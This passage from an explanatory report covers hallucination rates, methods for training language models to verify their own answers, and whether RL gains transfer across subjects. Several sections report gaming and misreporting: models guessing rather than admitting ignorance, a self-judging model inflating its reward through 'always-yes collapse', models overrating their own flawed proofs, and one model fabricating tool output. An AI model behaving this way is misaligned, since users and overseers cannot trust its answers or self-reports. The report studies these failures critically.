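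This is the clearest case so far of a model having useful information and failing to act on it. But the unsolvable problems were ordinary ones that a language model had altered, for instance by deleting a key fact or adding an unrealistic condition, so the probes may have partly detected odd wording. They might therefore miss a gap such as a test result missing from a patient's notes, because the notes would still look normal.

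### How often current models guess

In November 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of this tendency with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The test penalises wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models it had tested were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one.

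The company also reports a "hallucination rate". This is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, among those it did not answer correctly. The latest figures for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and those for Claude and Gemini come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean for a user if every model answered 60% of the questions correctly, a figure chosen only for illustration.

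| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 97% |

Strong reasoning does not guarantee a low hallucination rate. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability and second for factual accuracy, yet it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same overall score of 53, but Argon's hallucination rate was 4%, while Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's at 51%. The comparison is imperfect because the overall index includes AA-Omniscience, so Argon's low hallucination rate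 helped its score.

Highly capable models can still guess often instead of admitting they don't know, and how often they guess can change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and GPT-6 Astra nearly halved that rate without becoming less accurate. This suggests that the rate depends largely on what developers reward, although these figures don't show how they trained the models.

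However, a low rate isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model can reach one by declining to answer almost every question. In September, the lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, and it belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning training. The rate therefore means little without the model's accuracy.

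## Can self-verification be trained directly?

Ordinary RLVR grades a model's answer but not its assessment of that answer, so self-verification improves only as a by-product. Developers can instead train it directly by showing a model a question with one of its own solutions, asking whether the solution is correct, and rewarding the model when its assessment is right.

### What a reward for verdicts encourages

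The model earns 1 if it accepts a right solution or rejects a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares several verdicts on the same solution, just as it compares several answers to the same problem. In the symbols of the accuracy formula (*a* for the share of right solutions, *h* and *f* for the rates of flagging wrong and right ones), the average reward is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

A model that solves 80% of its training problems can earn 0.8 by approving everything, without learning to spot a single error. If the developers select equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the average reward becomes

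½ + (*h* − *f*)/2

Approving everything or rejecting everything now earns 0.5. To earn more, the model has to flag wrong solutions more often than right ones.

### An early attempt to reward repair

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried rewarding a model for correcting its answers rather than for judging whether they were right. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, review its work and answer again. Before training, the review lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Rewarding the second answer did not fix this, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged.

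SCoRe trains a model in two stages. The first stage rewards the model's second answer while keeping its first answers close to those of the original model, so any improvement has to come from revision. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. The resulting model scored 60.0% on its first answers and 64.4% after review.

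After training, the share of wrong answers the model corrected on review rose only from about 10% to 14.5%, but the share of right answers it spoiled fell from 30% to 2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving right answers alone. These changes raised the break-even point, the first-answer accuracy below which review helps, from about 24% to 86%. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model on single attempts only, its first-answer accuracy was slightly higher, at 61.8%, but review lowered it to 59.4%.

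### Training on verdicts alone

Chen and colleagues, whose *Learning to Self-Verify* supplied the earlier evidence that solving and judging are separate skills, went further and removed the reward for solving altogether. Each training step works like this:

1. The model attempts 128 mathematics problems, eight times each, which produces 1,024 solutions.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and labels the solution right or wrong.
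3. The researchers' software discards malformed and overlong solutions, along with problems that the model never solved. From the rest it picks 128 solutions to a variety of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model judges each of these solutions and earns a reward when its verdict matches the label.

They repeated this for 1,000 steps, with fresh solutions each time, so the model always practised on the mistakes it was currently making. They then tested how accurately the models judged solutions written by a different model, a small one fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces:

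| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to verify helped at every size, but its advantage over training to solve shrank from 16 points in the smallest model to less than one in the largest. The claim that learning to solve doesn't teach checking fits the two smaller models much better than the largest. Bigger models might learn most of how to check from solving problems, but three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

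Training to verify also made the models about as good at solving problems as training to solve did. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to verify | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
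| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The 7-billion-parameter model needed only about a quarter of the tokens. Its average combines a better score than the solution-trained model's on MATH-500 (74.7% to 70.9%) with a much worse one on AIME 2025 (11.7% to 18.1%).

This result is less impressive because training to solve may not have helped the largest model much. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, tested the same 7-billion-parameter model without further training, and it averaged 41.2% on the five benchmarks that both papers used. Chen and colleagues' versions averaged 43.1% after training to solve and 43.8% after training to verify. The smallest model improved far more, from 15.5% to 24.0% after training to solve and 25.7% after training to verify. These comparisons are rough because the two papers used different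 prompts and sampling settings.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter traces to better-timed checks, which would let the model skip unnecessary ones. Another possibility is that training to solve problems lengthened the traces, as GRPO often does, while training to verify solutions left them closer to their original length.

A test with planted errors gives some support to the first explanation. GPT-4.1 rewrote the openings of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes. The verification-trained model still reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained one, whereas training the model to solve problems brought only a marginal improvement. This test required the model to overcome the error, while Kou and colleagues' test recorded only whether a model wrote a revision marker.

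The trained verdicts also helped choose among several sampled answers. Before any training, adding the smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote lowered its score on one benchmark, Minerva, from 14.3% to 10.7%. After verification training, adding the verdicts raised the score on three of four benchmarks and left Minerva unchanged.

### Training both skills at once

*Trust, But Verify* introduced RISE, which rewards a model for solving problems and judging solutions in the same update. The model solves a batch of problems, then judges a sample of its own solutions by predicting the score that the checking program gave them. Compared with otherwise identical training without the judging task, RISE raised judging accuracy from 26.8% to 74.5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 46.6% to 69.2% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Solving accuracy rose by only 0.4 and 1.2 points, respectively.

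The gains in judging are hard to interpret because the models got most of the harder problems wrong. On a benchmark where a model fails 90% of the time, it can judge its answers with 90% accuracy by rejecting them all. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the last column below shows roughly what it would have scored by always giving whichever verdict was more often right:

| Benchmark | Own answers right | Verdicts right | Same verdict every time |
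|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.8% | 83.8% | 75% |
| AMC 2023 | 55.9% | 72.5% | 56% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | 65.9% | 63% |
| Minerva | 34.6% | 48.6% | 65% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 75.0% | 88% |

The verdicts clearly carried information on MATH-500 and AMC. They may have done so on the other three benchmarks too, but showing this would require separate values for *h* and *f*, not just accuracy. The smallest model's verdicts were right 74.5% of the time on average, slightly less than the 76% or so it would have scored by rejecting every answer. Without RISE, that model solved 24.0% of the problems and its verdicts were right 26.8% of the time, as they would be if it approved nearly every answer. Part of RISE's gain may therefore come from the model rejecting more answers.

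Liu and colleagues also give an example of a better check. The task is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The ordinary model proposed 222, noted that it was even and that its digits added up to a multiple of 3, and declared it verified. Those checks show only that 222 is a multiple of 6. The RISE model proposed 2,220 and also confirmed that it ended in 0. Its check was sounder, but the example doesn't show the model correcting an error, because its answer was right before it checked.

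*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) had each model write its solution and its verdict on that solution in one response, which cut training time to between 51% and 71% of RISE's. A model earned 1 for approving a right answer, 0.5 for rejecting a right answer, 0.25 for rejecting a wrong answer, and nothing for approving a wrong answer. Early in training, the models approved almost all their answers, and their rewards rose only because more of those answers were right. They did not begin to identify their errors until their progress at solving problems slowed.

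This reward also affects how confident the model must be to approve an answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, approving it gives an expected reward of *p*, and rejecting it gives 0.25 + 0.25*p*. Approving gives the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above one third, so a model that maximises this reward will approve an answer it considers 60% likely to be wrong.

### Checking the checker

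A final answer can be right even though the reasoning is wrong, and a proof may have no final answer to compare with a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model, the verifier, to judge whole proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and predicted its score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

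The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score and justify it with a flaw that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the analyses too, and trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores, although those quality figures came from the meta-verifier itself.

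The same problem of overconfidence appeared when a model had to write a proof and assess it in one response. It tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues gave the quality of the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. If we ignore half marks and assume that the analysis is sound, the rewards are:

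| | Proof is sound | Proof is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls it sound | 1.00 | 0 |
| Model calls it flawed | 0.76 | 0.24 |

A model that maximises this reward should call a proof sound only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be sound, a stricter standard than FABSVer's.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians who graded the results found that it had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

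Passing 64 checks is strong evidence only if the checks miss flaws independently of one another. If each had an independent 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the model can't recognize that flaw, every check will miss it.

### Where the labels come from

All these methods need an outside source of judgments about which solutions are right. SCoRe, RISE, FABSVer and *Learning to Self-Verify* use answer keys during training. DeepSeekMath-V2 started with expert scores. Automated labels replaced the experts in its last two rounds of training, but the models that produced those labels had learned from expert scores. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) needs no human labels of errors, but it does need reference solutions. It trains a verifier to imitate a copy of itself that can see the reference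 solution and so can more easily find gaps in the attempt.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained models without outside labels to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". A language model judged each requirement, and the reward was the share judged to be met. With a separate model as the judge, training raised scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by up to 11.1 points.

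When the model judged its own responses, however, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Its verdicts now determined its reward, so it could increase that reward by judging more leniently. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" and stabilised training partly by adding examples with trusted labels.

Agreement among a model's own answers can sometimes replace labels. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, treated the most common of several answers as correct. When the answers disagreed too much, they had the model judge the leading candidates and skipped the problem if none passed. On six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 31.3% to 42.5%, compared with 45.6% for standard GRPO with real labels. An 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 31.1% to 44.4%, compared with 50.6%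 for GRPO with real labels.

That is a large share of the gain without any labelling. But the method relies on the most common answer usually being right, and if the model makes the same mistake every time, training will reinforce it. Counting votes also requires short answers that either match or don't, which rules out most reports and legal advice.

### Proofs that a computer can check

External verification has succeeded most clearly in formal mathematics. In the programming language Lean, a proof is written as code, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and many of the proofs came with Lean versions.

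Lean is close to the ideal checker in the accuracy formula. It rejects essentially every invalid formal proof (*h* ≈ 1) and accepts every valid one (*f* = 0), so checking can only help. Poor judgement by the model does no harm, since it can keep trying until a proof passes. This also explains why models could improve so fast at mathematics while still guessing on factual questions.

But Lean checks only the theorem someone has written in it. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample.

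A more common problem is that the Lean code covers less than the paper does. Xena counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Three of the papers without Lean code have been withdrawn because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean would catch.

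The same distinction applies to OpenAI's December 2026 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem, which provides one counterexample. The six papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

### Subjects without a checker

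No program can confirm a diagnosis or a legal opinion the way Lean confirms a proof. Software can check some parts of professional work exactly, such as whether a dose is calculated correctly, a cited case exists or a balance sheet adds up. But a correctly calculated dose of the wrong drug would pass, much as Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Choosing the right drug is often harder than calculating the dose.

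For the rest, DeepSeekMath-V2 offers the most promising method. Experts grade a sample of work, a verifier learns from their grades, and a second verifier checks whether the errors reported by the first are real. Some teams have already built verifiers for medical answers. The method would cost more in medicine or law than in mathematics, and the experts would probably disagree more often.

Disagreement matters less if it is random. Suppose a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random in a balanced set. The average reward for verdicts becomes

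½ + (1 − 2*e*)(*h* − *f*)/2

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the extra reward for good judgement shrinks by a fifth, but the model still earns the most by telling right answers from wrong ones. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the doctors who label the examples all overlook the same rare disease, the verifier will be rewarded for overlooking it too, and a test based on their labels will not reveal the problem.

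## Do gains from mathematics and code carry over to other subjects?

Transfer is improvement on kinds of tasks that the training did not include. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics might make a model better at answering medical questions. Developers hope for transfer because answer keys are plentiful in mathematics but scarce in most professions.

Most of the research measures only scores, and a higher score in a new subject does not show that checking has transferred. A model might do better on legal questions because it reads them more carefully, or because it has learned to format its answers for the grading program. It might also check its legal reasoning more often without scoring any higher, if it has no good way to tell whether that reasoning is sound.

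### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains to other subjects. To compare models with different starting points, they defined a Transferability Index. For a group of tests *g*, they first average the relative gains:

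Δ*R*_g = average of (trained score − base score) / base score

The index then compares this with the same average for mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × Δ*R*_g / Δ*R*_math

An index of 50 means the relative gain outside mathematics was half the gain in mathematics. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning had consistently higher indices than models fine-tuned on worked examples, whatever their size or family.

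Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, by both methods on the same mathematics problems. They trained one version with GRPO and the other to imitate correct traces from a larger model.

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
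| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HEAD-QA (health care) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning beat imitation on every test here except ACPBench, but the size of the transfer is much less clear. Huan and colleagues give the reinforcement-learning model an index of 79.6 for reasoning outside mathematics, but ACPBench supplied about 87% of the relative gain because the base model's starting score on it was so low. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured the same base model at 54.3% on ACPBench. Using that starting score would lower the index to about 14.

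The index can also be high when the gain in mathematics is small. A third version of the model, which imitated shorter solutions, had an index of 741.5 even though it got worse at programming and health care. The sign of the index is therefore more informative than its size, though even the sign can depend on one test.

The imitating model's 2.3% on HaluEval has a similar problem. HaluEval questions require a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero probably means the model rarely answered in the required form. That would still be a serious fault in practice, but it isn't evidence that the model forgot any facts.

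### Which subjects gain

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, a different team (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied where transfer happens. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six subjects, each with an automatic reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time and, like the earlier study, measured each model's scores on all six.

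Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from another subject. At logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables, they mostly improved only when the training included those tasks. Training on other subjects also helped more on easy tests than on hard ones, raising scores much more on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024.

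Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning practice helped them use that material. Their comparison of finished models includes Guru-7B, which was trained on all six subjects, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which started from the same base model but was trained mainly on mathematics.

| Test | Guru-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B |
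|---|---|---|
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 39.4% | 1.0% |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2% | 54.1% |
| FinQA (figures in financial reports) | 34.7% | 37.6% |

Training on logic greatly improved results on logic puzzles, but training on tables gave no advantage on FinQA, which the researchers also class as a table task. The larger models also scored nearly the same on FinQA, at 46.1% and 45.2%. Guru's training set included problems from HiTab but not from FinQA, so part of the HiTab advantage may come from familiarity with that dataset. FinQA requires a lot of arithmetic, which may be why a mathematics model did so well on it.

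Gains from mathematics do not necessarily carry over better in larger models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on Guru's mathematics problems. The models improved steadily on unseen mathematics, but only marginally on HumanEval, a programming test, and on a set of science questions. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles. These three tests had only 164 to 200 questions each, too few to reliably detect a change of two or three points.

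The weak result for programming seems to conflict with the finding that code benefits from other subjects, but the difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a model trained on harder mathematics problems scored higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on a mixture (21.7% against 15.8%), but lower on HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%). Its HumanEval accuracy collapsed after about 100 training steps. Their main comparison used the best version from each run, which would hide such a late collapse, while Tan and colleagues trained on the filtered problems from easiest to hardest.

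*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) included tests closer to professional work. It compared 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests that included medical, legal and financial questions. Scores rose by an average of 2.87% on the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19% on the others.

Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B had a large influence on both averages because it gained 30.12% on code and lost 23.31% on other subjects. If each model counts equally in the averages, leaving this one out would change them to roughly +1.3% and −2.0%. The average for other subjects also isn't an estimate for professional work, because those subjects include mathematics when a model was trained only on code.

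Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-based subjects, with 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with medicine, law or finance. Training on knowledge-based subjects helped with mathematics and code, but gains in one such subject did not carry over well to another. The main version of this experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which probably knew little medicine or law to begin with, and better reasoning can't make up for facts that a model never learned.

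### The same training, opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, for 200 steps of GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. The table gives the change in each score in percentage points.

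| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| HEAD-QA (health care) | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 |
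| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | −6.7 | −1.0 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | −7.7 | −1.2 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, although some of the changes were tiny. Both models got worse at following instructions, spotting false answers and refusing harmful requests.

This is good evidence that the training problems alone don't determine what transfers. However, Gemma had already learned to follow instructions when the experiment began, whereas Qwen was a base model. Gemma also gained only 2.2 points on average across four mathematics tests, compared with 12.1 for Qwen, so it had much less improvement to carry over. Some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to answer in the expected way. Its score on CoQA rose from 11.8% to 53.6%, a very large change for a model that had practised only mathematics.

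HEAD-QA is the closest of these tests to medicine, but its results provide little evidence about medical reasoning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues scored the model on the answer it assigned the highest probability, without letting it write out its working first, so a model that had learned to reason or check more carefully had no chance to do so.

The results also differ from those of Huan and colleagues, who used the same base model, source of problems and algorithm. In their experiment, Qwen's HaluEval score rose by 5 points instead of falling by 6.7, and its AIME 2024 score reached 55.7% instead of 33.1%. Differences in training and test settings can evidently change a result by more than the transfer researchers are trying to measure. A gain or loss of a few points in a single run is therefore weak evidence of whether skills transfer.

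### How one change can help and harm

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain their results by dividing an answer into two stages. The model first chooses a strategy *z* for a question *x*, and then carries it out to produce an answer *y*:

π(*z*, *y* | *x*) = π(*z* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to each choice. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that succeed on the training problems more likely. The model also uses them more on a new question, *x*′, to the extent that its internal representation of that question overlaps with its representation of the training problems. With a single training problem and an overlap of *c*, the new probability of a strategy is proportional to

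π₀(*z* | *x*′) × [π_t(*z* | *x*) / π₀(*z* | *x*)]^*c*

where π₀ is the model before training and π_t is the model after *t* steps.

Suppose a model can answer a question by calculating or by recalling a fact. On the training problem, it initially uses each strategy half the time, and training raises calculation to 90%. On a new question, it calculates 40% of the time and recalls 60% before training. If the overlap is 0.5, the weights become 0.4 × √1.8 ≈ 0.54 for calculating and 0.6 × √0.2 ≈ 0.27 for recalling. After training, the model therefore calculates about 67% of the time on the new question and recalls 33%.

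Training has helped with new questions that require calculation, but the same change has hurt performance on questions that require a fact, even though the fact is still stored in the model. This would reconcile most of the earlier findings. Training on mathematics could help with science and hurt tool use in one model, and do the reverse in another that started with different tendencies. It could also raise or lower pass@1024 without teaching the model any new strategies.

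One of Qwen's failures may illustrate such a change. A ToolUse question required five facts about axolotls, with sources. The base model made one correct request to a tool and stopped. The trained model made the same request, but then requested the tool's output, made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the original request. Continuing to work on a problem often helps in mathematics, but here it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

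For each of 240 questions, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared 16 responses from Qwen before training with 16 from after training to see whether its strategies had changed. A language model sorted the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses. But all the questions came from mathematics, programming and science, so the comparison doesn't show what happened on tests such as HaluEval.

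The theory is also better at explaining results than predicting them. To predict whether training on mathematics will help with contract law, researchers would need to know which strategies contract law requires and how much the model's representations of the two subjects overlap. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the first 200 training steps to predict the later course of training. Their predictions were fairly accurate on mathematics tests but less reliable for programming and planning.

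### Do the rewards have to be for correct answers?

A model's score can rise during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to solving the training problems. Cheng, Hao and colleagues note that other researchers have raised models' mathematics scores even with random or incorrect rewards. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with artificial logic problems.

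Each problem gives a list of facts and rules, such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", but with invented words in place of the real properties. It then lists four conclusions, only one of which follows. The researchers build a proof for each conclusion, then break three of the proofs by removing or reversing one fact or rule in each. The model has to work through each conclusion to find the one whose proof is complete.

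The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with its long-reasoning mode switched off, in four ways, then tested it on new logic problems and eight other benchmarks.

| Training on the logic problems | New logic problems | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for correct format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
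| Imitating correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

Only the reward for correct answers improved performance on other tasks. The choice of logic problems used for training also mattered. Longer training on harder problems with the richest set of logical rules raised the average score to 60.1%, while training with the simplest rules never raised it much above 52%.

Scores rose by an average of 7.1 points on the six other tests in mathematics and 3.9 points on the two in science. The experiment shows that training on logic can help with mathematics and, to a smaller extent, science, but it did not include tests in medicine or law.

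The gain may also come from longer responses. Responses on the logic problems grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens when the model was rewarded for correct answers, but shrank under the format-only and random rewards. The researchers had switched off Qwen3-4B's long-reasoning mode, and the training may have partly restored that behavior. Comparing the trained model with the original in its long-reasoning mode would help separate these possibilities.

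The poor result for imitation probably doesn't apply to every form of it. The example proofs were short and contained no false starts, so the model learned to write a finished proof without searching for one. Its correct answers contained an average of 6.6 logical statements, compared with 50.5 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues checked the latter model's statements with a theorem prover and found that 94.6% were true. This makes it unlikely that the model was mostly guessing and then writing plausible reasoning, but they checked only correct answers to the logic problems and did not count how often the model checked its own work.

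### Does checking carry over?

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested checking more directly. The researchers built a benchmark that separates five skills: calculation, listing every case, simulating a process, recalling facts and "diagnostic" reasoning. It covers mathematics, science, code and everyday tasks that need little reasoning.

Bai and colleagues created the diagnostic questions by inserting a small error, such as a reversed sign or a dropped condition, into correct reasoning. The model had to find and correct the error. In one everyday example, a document describes *Villainous* as a Cartoon Network series and later mislabels it. The researchers compared base models with versions trained on mathematics, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning, including the 14-billion-parameter models from Huan and colleagues' experiment.

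Reinforcement learning improved the five skills fairly evenly, in physics as well as mathematics. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, diagnostic scores rose steadily in mathematics and more gradually in physics. Both kinds of training transferred weakly to everyday tasks. This suggests that some ability to find errors carries over from mathematics to a related science, but much less carries over to tasks with a different structure.

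Imitation had less even effects. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it roughly tripled the diagnostic score in mathematics but lowered the scores for listing cases and for simulation. So the method that transfers worse overall can produce the larger gain in finding errors, which an average score would not show.

Bai and colleagues' scoring of the diagnostic questions makes the result harder to interpret. They say that a response needed both a correct answer and an explicit self-check, but also that the evaluation read only the final answer. If the self-check counted, a model that had imitated traces full of "wait, let's recheck" would have had an advantage. The questions also asked the model to find errors planted in reasoning it was given, which is different from noticing its own mistakes.

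In HaluEval, a model judges whether someone else's answer is false. In one item, the background text dates *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846, and the proposed answer is that *First for Women* started first. Qwen correctly rejected this answer before Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained it on mathematics, but accepted it afterwards. This is a selected example, and Huan and colleagues found an improvement on HaluEval. But it shows that a model can get much better at mathematics and still fail a simple comparison of dates that it previously got right.

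### What could explain the pattern?

The idea that training brings out knowledge already in the base model fits much of the evidence. Mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining text, and models improve most easily in these subjects. The idea may also explain why Gemma gained so little, since its earlier training could already have brought out much of its knowledge. But Cheng, Hao and colleagues inferred how familiar each subject was rather than measuring it. Medicine is a useful test because large models are pretrained on a great deal of medical text. If knowledge were enough, training on mathematics should help large models with medical questions more than it helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained.

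Shared step-by-step structure would explain why mathematics and code help each other, but it doesn't explain the results on zebra puzzles very well. Like mathematics problems, these puzzles have strict rules and a single answer, yet training on mathematics barely improved models' performance on them or made it worse. Training on artificial logic, however, did help with mathematics. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference on its own. The difference may arise because logic problems require the model to explore and reject several options, while many mathematics problems can be solved by a familiar method.

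If checking were responsible for transfer, the largest gains should come on tasks where answers are easy to check. Zebra puzzles are also evidence against this explanation, because a proposed solution is easy to test against each clue. However, easy checking only helps if the model can produce a nearly correct solution first. None of these studies measured both how hard answers were to check and how often the model checked them, so this explanation remains largely untested.

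Forgetting can explain why training on mathematics or code makes a model worse at other subjects, but not why it makes a model better at them. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a model's internal representations less than imitation did, and they suggest that this protects its other abilities. On tasks that need little reasoning, though, the changes were almost the same size in the model trained by reinforcement learning (36.9 on their scale) and the one that imitated long traces (38.2), yet the first scored 53.2% on average and the second 21.1%. The size of the change therefore can't fully explain the difference in scores. Some losses may come from choosing the wrong strategy or answer format, which a developer might be able to correct with a little further training.

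Prior knowledge probably explains more of the gains than the other three explanations do, and a change of strategy plausibly explains many of the losses. Neither explanation is precise enough for a hospital or law firm to predict whether a particular model trained on mathematics will be better at medical or legal work.

### Models trained on many subjects

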